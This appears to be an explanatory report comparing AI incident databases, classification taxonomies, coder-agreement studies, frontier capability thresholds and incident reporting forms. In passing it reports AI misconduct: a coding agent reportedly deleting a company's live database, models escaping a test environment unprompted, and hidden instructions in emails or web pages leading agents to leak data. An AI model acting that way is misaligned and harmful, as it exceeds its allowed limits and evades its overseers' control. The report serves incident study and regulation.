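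These sizes are not comparable. The website Globaia gives the OECD's total and lists over 5,000 entries for the AI Incident Database, but that is roughly the database's number of source documents, not incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 documents in the database in October 2025.

The number of events per OECD entry also varies widely. The Hugging Face breach has many entries, while the single entry *Meta's AI Moderation Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices* (2026) covers a study that documented more than 3,500 cases.

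Human editors avoid some of this confusion, but the counts depend on when they add incidents. Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo and several involving self-driving vehicles. Editors found some of these by working through older reporting, so a chart of incidents by date of entry would partly reflect what the editors were researching that summer.

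MIT's tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database, so it omits any event missing from the database. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the firm Arcola AI operates a language model that classifies the database's reports.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) limited *The Agent Incident Registry* to AI agents and similar systems. They gathered 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and required a source and a supporting quotation for every record. They classified events as either realised harm or demonstrations that harm was possible. Realised harm includes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, which counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

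The registry shows how much a statistic can depend on the way cases come to light:

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the records, 38% involve realised harm. That share would fall if security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, even if agents became no safer. When Kumar and colleagues looked only at generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the share was 24%. When they removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, it rose to 40%.

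### What news reports leave out

The other four collections rely heavily on the press. Hoffmann and Frase found that English-language articles made up more than 99% of the AI Incident Database's reports in March 2023. They expected the database to undercount events elsewhere and to favour harms that make good news stories.

The bias matters most when people look for trends. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI-related incidents rose 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues explain that such a count depends on how often a system causes harm for a given amount of use, how much people use it, and how often anyone reports the harm. If people drive twice as many miles in self-driving cars and the press covers 15% of crashes instead of 10%, reported crashes triple even though each mile is as safe as before.

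Self-driving cars are unusual because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and the distance driven. Abraham and colleagues compared those records with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025. The database had no incidents in 57% of the months, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. They concluded that statistical models could not determine risk from such data alone, and proposed that panels of experts judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established.

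Without such judgements, informal claims can spread widely. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post on the AI Incident Database's site which said that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing the claim to a "study".

News reports also rarely cover events inside laboratories. According to the machine-assigned labels on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, only 22 of 988 incidents occurred before a system's release. Most of the escapes from test environments that concerned regulators in 2026 happened before release.

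Reporters rarely have enough evidence to establish what caused an incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that public databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Suppose an agent sends a customer's data to a stranger because of instructions hidden on a web page. Its developer may have failed to filter what it reads, its operator may have let it visit an unsafe site, or the agent may have misunderstood whose instructions to follow. An investigator would need the agent's activity logs and details of its tools to work out which of these contributed.

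### How the taxonomies work

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies incidents by technical cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for public reports that contain little technical detail. An annotator works in three steps:

1. Identify the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which is usually plain from the report.
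2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use them and expert knowledge to judge which technology the system probably used.
3. Look up incidents with the same technology, and judge which technical failure probably caused the harm.

In the AI Incident Database's *GMF* taxonomy, annotators mark each label "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is probably right. They attach the relevant passage and can add reasons. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential. Most of the uncertainty is about causes. Only three incidents have a goal marked as potential, but 26 have a limited dataset marked as a potential failure.

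The two labels, "known" and "potential", let readers choose how much uncertainty to accept. For example, annotators marked "distributional bias", a fault arising from unrepresentative data, as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25. But annotators who borrow from earlier cases can repeat earlier mistakes. If annotators wrongly blamed biased data for the first few translation errors, the next annotator would have a reason to blame it again, and the growing number of cases would look like evidence for that cause.

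The GMF taxonomy fits misuse poorly. Paeth and colleagues point out that a deepfake can cause harm without any technical failure, so the annotator has no technical cause to record.

CSET's harm taxonomy classifies incidents by the harm to the victim. Annotators check whether a case meets CSET's definition of AI harm, and classify the harm as tangible or intangible. Tangible harm means physical injury (even scraped skin), financial loss or physical damage. The intangible harms they look for in particular are harmful content such as hate speech, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

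Intangible harm causes more disagreement. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football match in which an AI-controlled camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. CSET's annotators separate actual from potential harm only when the harm is tangible, partly because news reports seldom contain enough detail to make that distinction for intangible harm.

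The definition of harm also changes the statistics. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 15 education incidents among those CSET annotated, but only six met CSET's definition of AI harm.

MIT supplies two taxonomies, which it originally developed for risks. The causal taxonomy has three fields:

- **Entity:** whether the AI, a human or something else was the main cause.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was intentional, unintentional or unclear.
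- **Timing:** whether it happened before or after the system's release, or at no clear time.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, divided into 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues class it as a taxonomy of harm, but it mixes harms with causes. The two domains with the most incidents in the AI Incident Database are "malicious actors and misuse", with 283, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations", with 261. Together they account for 55% of the labelled incidents, and neither name describes what happened to a victim. No domain is specific to death or physical injury, so a fatal crash by a self-driving car could share the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" with a chatbot's arithmetic mistake.

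MIT rates severity separately. Its *AI Incident Tracker* page describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), which the language model applies to ten types of harm. An analyst who uses both sets of labels can tell the crash from the arithmetic mistake.

### One mistranslation in every taxonomy

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* reports that he was standing beside a bulldozer, which alarmed the police because attackers had used bulldozers before. No Arabic-speaking officer had read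 the post before the arrest.

The case is number 72 in the AI Incident Database, which has 26 reports on it. The database's *Palestinian Facebook users* page lists that whole group as the harmed party and gives "hurt them" as the Hebrew translation, so even a well-documented record can contain a small discrepancy.

Pittaras and McGregor use this incident to demonstrate GMF, and code its goal as translation. The other labels here are ones that an annotator could reasonably choose:

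| Taxonomy | Likely labels | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Known goal: translation. Potential failure: poor generalisation to new text, or a limited dataset | What engineers might need to repair | The arrest and the officers' failure to check |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Harm to civil liberties; no tangible harm unless he lost money or was hurt | What happened to the man | Why the translation was wrong |
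| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after release | Nobody intended the error | The police's part in the harm |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Lack of capability or robustness | The event resembles other technical errors | The arrest |
| Severity, in CSET's first edition | Minor or moderate | Roughly how bad it was | What kind of harm it was, and its cause |

Several of these choices are open to dispute. The tracker's model has to choose one category, but an annotator could assign the case to "false or misleading information", or to "unequal performance across groups" if the software handled Arabic worse than other languages. "Overreliance and unsafe use" also fits, because the police trusted a translation that nobody had checked.

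CSET's autonomy field raises a similar problem. The software translated the post without human oversight, which suggests the highest of the three levels, but it supplied information to officers who decided what to do, which suggests the lowest. The level depends on whether the event being classified is the translation or the arrest.

The label "limited dataset" suggests collecting more Arabic text, while "overreliance" suggests requiring an Arabic speaker to check a post before an arrest. The check would probably have been cheaper and would have caught other translation errors too.

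The Agent Incident Registry has a label for incidents in which a human acted on the system's output, which describes the police's role well. But the registry excludes this case because it starts in 2022 and requires a mechanism specific to agents.

### How often coders agree

The most direct test of these taxonomies is a pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents under five schemes: severity, the AI Act's risk levels, the causal taxonomy, domains and subdomains. They could use only the reports on those incidents.

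For the graded schemes, MIT used a weighted version of kappa, in which the penalty for disagreement is the square of the distance between the two reviewers' grades. The penalty is 1 if they choose grades 2 and 3, and 9 if they choose grades 1 and 4. The reviewers' weighted kappa was 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels and only 0.31 for severity. Each incident had ten severity ratings, one for each type of harm. Most types of harm are probably absent from any one incident, which tends to lower kappa.

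The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels. MIT compared eight language models against these labels. Several models matched or exceeded the human baseline on severity, domains and causes, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. After MIT clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the baseline on all five schemes.

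With only ten incidents, reclassifying one changes the exact-match rate by ten percentage points. MIT also measured the improvement on the same ten incidents it had used to revise the instructions. It plans a larger study that will hold back some human-reviewed incidents for checking.

The comparison also favours the models, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus. If two people each classify 80% of cases correctly in a yes-or-no task, and their errors are independent, they will agree with each other on 68% of cases. If their discussion always produces the right answer, a model that is right 75% of the time will agree with the consensus on 75% of cases. It will appear to beat the 68% human baseline although it is less accurate than either person.

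Other studies have measured agreement on different aspects of incidents:

| Study | What people and models classified | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Whether incidents matched the topic of injuries involving self-driving vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| The same | Whether incidents matched the topic of AI chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |
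| Popchanovska and colleagues | How organisations and authorities responded to incidents | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Which work tasks the AI was involved in | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 |

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used three human raters for the vehicle topic and four for chatbots. Its figures are averages over pairs of raters. It calls the exercise a sanity check because there were too few pairs to show that the model was as good as people. One person's labels matched the model's perfectly on chatbots, possibly because that person had seen the model's labels.

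*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) had two researchers and a model label 100 incidents. As in MIT's pilot, agreement rose, here from 0.76 to 0.97, after the instructions were revised and the same cases were tested again. Popchanovska and colleagues' two annotators also agreed far less on one type of response, protection against conflicts of interest, than the overall figure suggests, with a kappa of just 0.17.

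These studies used different incidents and coders, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the gap between 0.89 for work tasks and 0.31 for severity is plausible, because a news story usually mentions what the AI was doing, whereas grading severity requires judgement. That reliance on judgement is awkward for regulators, because the EU's duty to report depends partly on whether harm is "serious". Companies know more about an event than journalists do, which should help them grade it, but they also have a reason to grade it low.

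Some collections have reviewers check the labels instead of publishing agreement scores. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate differences between annotators, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. The AI Incident Database has separate fields for individual annotators' assessments, so other researchers could measure how often the annotators agreed. Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic, because their second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels.

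### Several taxonomies, incomplete coverage

The AI Incident Database offers the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies side by side because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. An engineer and a civil rights lawyer, for example, would want different labels for the mistranslation, and both would be right. Each contributor remains responsible for its own taxonomy, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*, so the editors don't have to settle the disagreement.

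Sidhu and colleagues support this approach but object that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the full database. By the end of July 2026, 1,618 incident numbers were in use. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents (about 19% of that total) between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. GMF covered 188 (about 12%) in 2024, and the database's page for MIT's labels covers 988 (about 61%).

An analyst therefore cannot use the database's labels to tell whether, for example, biased data is causing more rights violations than it did five years ago. That would require incidents with both GMF and CSET labels, and in 2024 at most 188 could have had both. CSET's labels also end two years before the breakouts of summer 2026.

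MIT's tracker partly addresses the objection, because its language model has classified the whole database on MIT's own website. MIT reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and scams rose each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. However, when the total is growing, a category's share can fall even as its number of incidents rises. For example, if robustness failures went from 40 of 100 incidents in one year to 60 of 300 in another, their share would halve while their number rose by half.

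Changes in the labels can reflect changes in the classifier as well as in the incidents themselves. The model labelled 42% of the AI Incident Database's set of 988 incidents as intentional, whereas MIT puts the share at about half across the tracker. Newer incidents may include more deliberate fraud, but a change in the model or its instructions could also affect the figure. MIT intends to reclassify the whole database with a new model. Analysts will then need to use the new labels for old incidents too, because a chart that mixed old and new labels could show a trend caused only by the change of model.

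The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) gives preference to new taxonomies that their creators have already applied to all relevant incidents, will maintain, and can map to other major taxonomies. Classifying every incident by hand would be expensive, but estimating trends does not require it. Coding a random sample of 100 incidents from each recent year under every taxonomy could show the share in any category to within about ten percentage points.

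## Capability and capability threshold

Regulators of frontier models have to judge both incidents and capabilities. Incident databases record what AI systems have done. A capability is what a model can do when testers prompt it well, give it suitable tools and let it try properly.

Capability is easy to confuse with behaviour, propensity and risk. If a coding agent can delete its own log files, that is a capability. Each deletion is a behaviour, and the rate of deletion, say three in every 10,000 ordinary tasks, measures the agent's propensity, or tendency, to delete them. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, so the developer could lower it without changing the model, for example by keeping a second copy of the logs.

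The EU's Code of Practice lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, and the Hugging Face breach suggests why. OpenAI set out to measure its models' hacking capability, but it also learned about a propensity when the models left the test without being told to. A form that covered only capabilities would have no place to record that escape.

Developers' terms sometimes combine a model's capabilities with how it is used. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages its most severe risks, has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act on their own and to deceive. Access depends on the user as well as the model, so the same model could be below this threshold in a call centre and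 above it inside Anthropic, where it helps to train its successors.

### How testers infer a capability

One success shows that a model can do something, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one.

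Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Testers may let the model reason step by step, give it better tools, or take the best of many attempts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that some tests in the policy's first year had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated the models' capabilities.

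In June, METR (2026), one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, so the tests could not establish the upper limit of its abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

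For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran few tests of its own. It had access for ten business days, during which it could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic could review and edit the draft summary, but METR approved the final text.

To make findings comparable, a record of a test should at least identify the model version, its tools, the number of attempts, who ran the test and whether the safeguards were on. If a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks with its filters off and 2% with them on, both figures are correct. The 60% figure describes what a thief with a copy of the model's weights could do, and the 2% figure is closer to what an ordinary customer could do.

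### What counts as crossing a threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which a developer or regulator must act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two thresholds. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. The framework bars the release of a High model until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Once a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

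Anthropic's thresholds have changed more often. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy tied capabilities to "AI Safety Levels" and promised a pause if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the industry, because the company doubted that it could make the world safer by stopping while others continued. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. One revision clarified the threshold for AI research and another changed the threshold for new biological weapons, so a regulator that cites an Anthropic threshold has to cite the version too.

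Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability levels" for levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. Its September 2025 framework sets them for misuse, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and for machine-learning research.

The laws instead specify which outcomes matter and leave companies to decide which capabilities lead to them. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Signatories define their own tiers of risk, mainly by capability. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by the size of the harm and requires large developers to set their own thresholds for capabilities that could cause it.

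Biology allows a fairly direct comparison:

| Term | What a model must be able to do | Whom it must help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Give meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Novices with a basic technical background |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention | Experts, or nobody |
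| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Significantly help to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Replace one of the few leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon | A well-funded team |
| Google DeepMind: first level | Give enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Groups with low to medium resources |
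| EU Code: systemic risk | Significantly lower the barriers to an attack, or increase its impact | Malicious actors |
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | Give expert-level help with a weapon, contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Anyone |

The novice thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough that a model crossing one would probably cross the other. The higher thresholds are less alike. Anthropic's covers a model that can replace a scarce specialist, while OpenAI's also covers a model that needs no people.

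Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. If developers compared each model with the best tools of the previous year, each might add too little help to cross the threshold, even if the total help became enormous. OpenAI avoids this by comparing with 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. Because OpenAI's baseline is two years earlier, the same model can show a larger improvement against it than against Anthropic's.

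Terms for harm also differ in the scale they cover. OpenAI's "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic notes that its "catastrophic risk" refers to harms such as existential threats and does not follow any statute's definition. A model that gives expert help to a poisoner who could kill 60 people would pose a catastrophic risk under California law, but the harm would fall well short of OpenAI's severe harm and of the COVID-scale events in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

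Companies deal with the mismatch by writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework relating its practices to California's law and the EU Code. Anthropic also covers statutory definitions in separate documents. Each company in effect maintains its own crosswalk, so a regulator comparing them would have to check that both had translated the law in the same way.

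In cybersecurity, one company's threshold may have no equivalent at another. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company may handle the risk under other policies. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. If a regulator asked both companies which of their models had crossed a cyber threshold, OpenAI would provide a list and Anthropic might leave the answer blank, but that would not mean Anthropic's models were worse at hacking.

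OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. This is a weaker claim than that Astra had shown the capability. Taking precautions on that basis is reasonable, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack, but a table that listed Astra simply as "Critical" would imply that the capability had been shown.

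### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared, based on what it expected, that a threshold for AI's contribution to AI research had been met. Faster research could bring all the other dangerous capabilities sooner, perhaps before anyone had prepared for them.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or there might be "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

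- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

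"Twice the rate" means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), and at twice the rate, one year would.

Doubling the rate therefore takes more than doubling the work of researchers. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach 81, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends a similar calculation to researchers' labour. New algorithms depend on both that labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. A two- to threefold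 increase would then require labour to speed up roughly four to nine times. Because easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, she guesses that the figure is now about ten, with wide uncertainty. A company could therefore describe the same situation as a twofold, threefold or tenfold speed-up. Anthropic reworded its threshold in April after readers pointed out that the old text could refer to researchers' productivity.

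Opinions about whether Anthropic had met the threshold changed quickly. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. That is consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR added that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

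On the same day, METR published a broader assessment based on 11 weeks of work and interviews with roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its main findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Because the threshold is two, careful analysts could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gave her own opinion that it showed Anthropic had already done so.

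On 9 November, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on observations of current models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

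This leaves an ambiguity in Anthropic's policy. The company promises a full external review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for AI research. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, it is unclear whether that promise applies yet. The gap may not matter in practice, because the company's plans for the threshold also include external review. The same gap in a law would leave room for legal disputes.

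There is a good case that an expectation should count. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend makes its safety decisions late. Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened. Erring on the side of caution also does relatively little harm, because the company's plans for the threshold consist of measures such as better security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and more testing.

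The main drawback is that outsiders cannot check an expectation without seeing the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic meant. A company could avoid a duty by forecasting slow progress, and nobody outside could contradict the forecast.

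Any shared vocabulary therefore needs an extra field to cover statements like OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's November filing. Along with the name of a threshold, a regulator would need to record whether the developer has demonstrated the capability, cannot rule it out or expects it. It would also need to know whether the statement refers to a model or the whole company.

What happens when a threshold is crossed also differs. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy allows but does not require a pause at the threshold for AI research.

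### Attempts at common terms

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and social interaction. Each scale has five levels, and the highest corresponds to human ability in that area. Experts designed the indicators mainly to help governments think about education and work, so they are easy for non-specialists to understand. The first ratings describe systems from late 2024 and are far out of date.

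The indicators would be unsuitable for judging danger even if they were updated more often. They measure general abilities, while the thresholds in biology concern one specific use of several abilities together. A model's problem-solving level does not show whether it could replace a weapons specialist. The levels are also broad, so two versions of a model can have the same rating even if one is much better at hacking.

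National AI institutes have taken a more practical approach by running the same tests together. Britain and the United States jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. An international network of institutes has since held joint exercises, including one in 2025 that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Its main purpose was to learn how testing methods affect results, rather than to rank the models. Institutes that agree on how many attempts to allow and which tools to provide are more likely to mean the same thing when they report that a model can do something. But they have not agreed on the level of capability at which a government must act, and most of them have no power to impose one.

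Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on managing the risk that powerful models are misused, including how to measure it. ISO has defined general AI terms, but its vocabulary sets no level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Anthropic recommends in its policy that countries harmonise their standards of evidence, which may be more achievable than harmonising the thresholds. Two regulators could then accept the same test report and still set different thresholds.

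### When a model update reaches a hospital

A sectoral regulator usually has a narrower question. For example, if a developer replaces the frontier model behind the hospital's summarising tool with a new version, the medical regulator must decide whether the tool needs fresh approval.

The frontier thresholds don't measure how well a model summarises patient records. The new version could cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research and summarise records as well as before, or cross no threshold and miss more allergies. If the old version missed 1% of recorded allergies and the new one misses 3%, omissions among 10,000 patients with allergies rise from about 100 to 300.

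The two kinds of regulator also measure different things. A test for dangerous capability measures the best a model can do with skilled help, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A hospital depends on how the model performs every time, with ordinary staff and the safeguards on. More elicitation would make the hospital's test less realistic, since a nurse will not ask for the same summary 20 times and pick the best. Safeguards can also cause harm in a hospital, for example if a filter meant to block questions about poisons also blocks one about an overdose.

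The medical regulator can still borrow the practice of recording test conditions. The toolmaker could run both versions on the same patient records, with the same instructions and filters, and compare the omissions. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 100 allergies, the old version would miss three or more about 8% of the time, so three omissions by the new one would be weak evidence that it is worse. With 1,000, the old version would be expected to miss 10 and the new one 30, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

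The FDA already has a procedure that could use such a test. The maker of an AI device can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they may affect patients. Once the agency authorises the plan, changes within it need no new application. This suits changes that the maker controls, but a frontier developer may update its model on its own schedule. The device maker would therefore need advance notice and continued access to the old version while it ran the comparison.

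Frontier thresholds become more useful when a tool can act. If the hospital's summariser became an agent that could change prescriptions or move data between systems, a new version with High cyber capability would be a reason to review its permissions, even if its summaries were as accurate as before. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings fits this case most closely, because it considers a system's access and how much people rely on it. A medical or banking regulator could ask about both without adopting Anthropic's threshold, and require a new review whenever an update or a change of permissions altered the answers.

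## Common report formats and standards for AI terms

Regulators who disagree about which incidents to collect can still collect the same facts about each one. Suppose two countries use the same form, which records whether anyone was harmed. One requires reports of both harm and near misses, and receives 200 reports in a year, 50 of them involving harm. The other requires reports only of harm and receives 60. Officials can compare the 50 harmful incidents in the first country with the 60 in the second, but they cannot compare near misses because the second country does not collect them.

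Product safety regulators already share a format on the OECD's public portal, where 47 jurisdictions list product recalls under the same 16 headings. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew on that portal when they designed the OECD's common form for reporting AI incidents.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources and kept 29: ten that appear in at least three of the sources and 19 that add details they considered essential. Three of the sources are the OECD's recalls portal, its scheme for classifying AI systems and its monitor of AI incidents, and the fourth is the AI Incident Database. None is a form that companies use to report to a regulator, and the resulting criteria suit public reporting better than enforcement.

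| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; wrongful or unintended use |
| People and planet (3) | None | Affected groups; effects on human rights; AI principles concerned |
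| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Link to training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

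A submitter can complete the OECD form without giving the date, the country or the name of the AI system. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a patient harmed by a faulty summary may not know which software produced it. Developers know which system was involved, so a regulator that collects reports from companies would need to make these fields compulsory. Perset and colleagues expect some users of the framework to do so.

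The framework leaves other matters to each country, including who must report, by when, and what the authorities do next. It is meant to complement national reporting systems, and countries that use it can keep their own legal definitions.

It does favor some definitions, though. For severity, the submitter chooses from the OECD's categories (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster) or writes in another term. A harmless case of deception that California calls a "critical safety incident" would have to be classed as some kind of hazard. Near misses and known weaknesses would both be labeled hazards. The options for breadth of deployment run from a pilot project to use across several countries, with none for a system still under test, so an escape during a laboratory evaluation would have to go under "other".

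### Four forms compared

*AI Incidents*, a CSET report by Dixon and Frase (2025), draws on a wider range of sources than the OECD did. It examines 12 databases and documents about AI, and reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Dixon and Frase propose nine components for a mandatory incident report. A central authority would set the minimum contents, and each agency would adapt them to its own field. They adopt the OECD's definition of an incident but separate near misses from hazards. Companies would have to report incidents and near misses, but reporting hazards would be voluntary.

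The European Commission has two templates for reporting serious incidents. *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems) (2025)* is a draft for companies that sell high-risk systems. The other, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, came out on 4 November 2025 and follows the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). act legal lists nine items that developers of these models must report, seven of them in the first report.

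| | OECD | CSET | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence (optional) | Start and end, if applicable | Start and end; detection; when the provider knew it had to report | Start and end, or best estimates |
| System identity | Name, version and developer (optional) | Technical documents on the system, model and training data | Registration number, product name, software version | The model |
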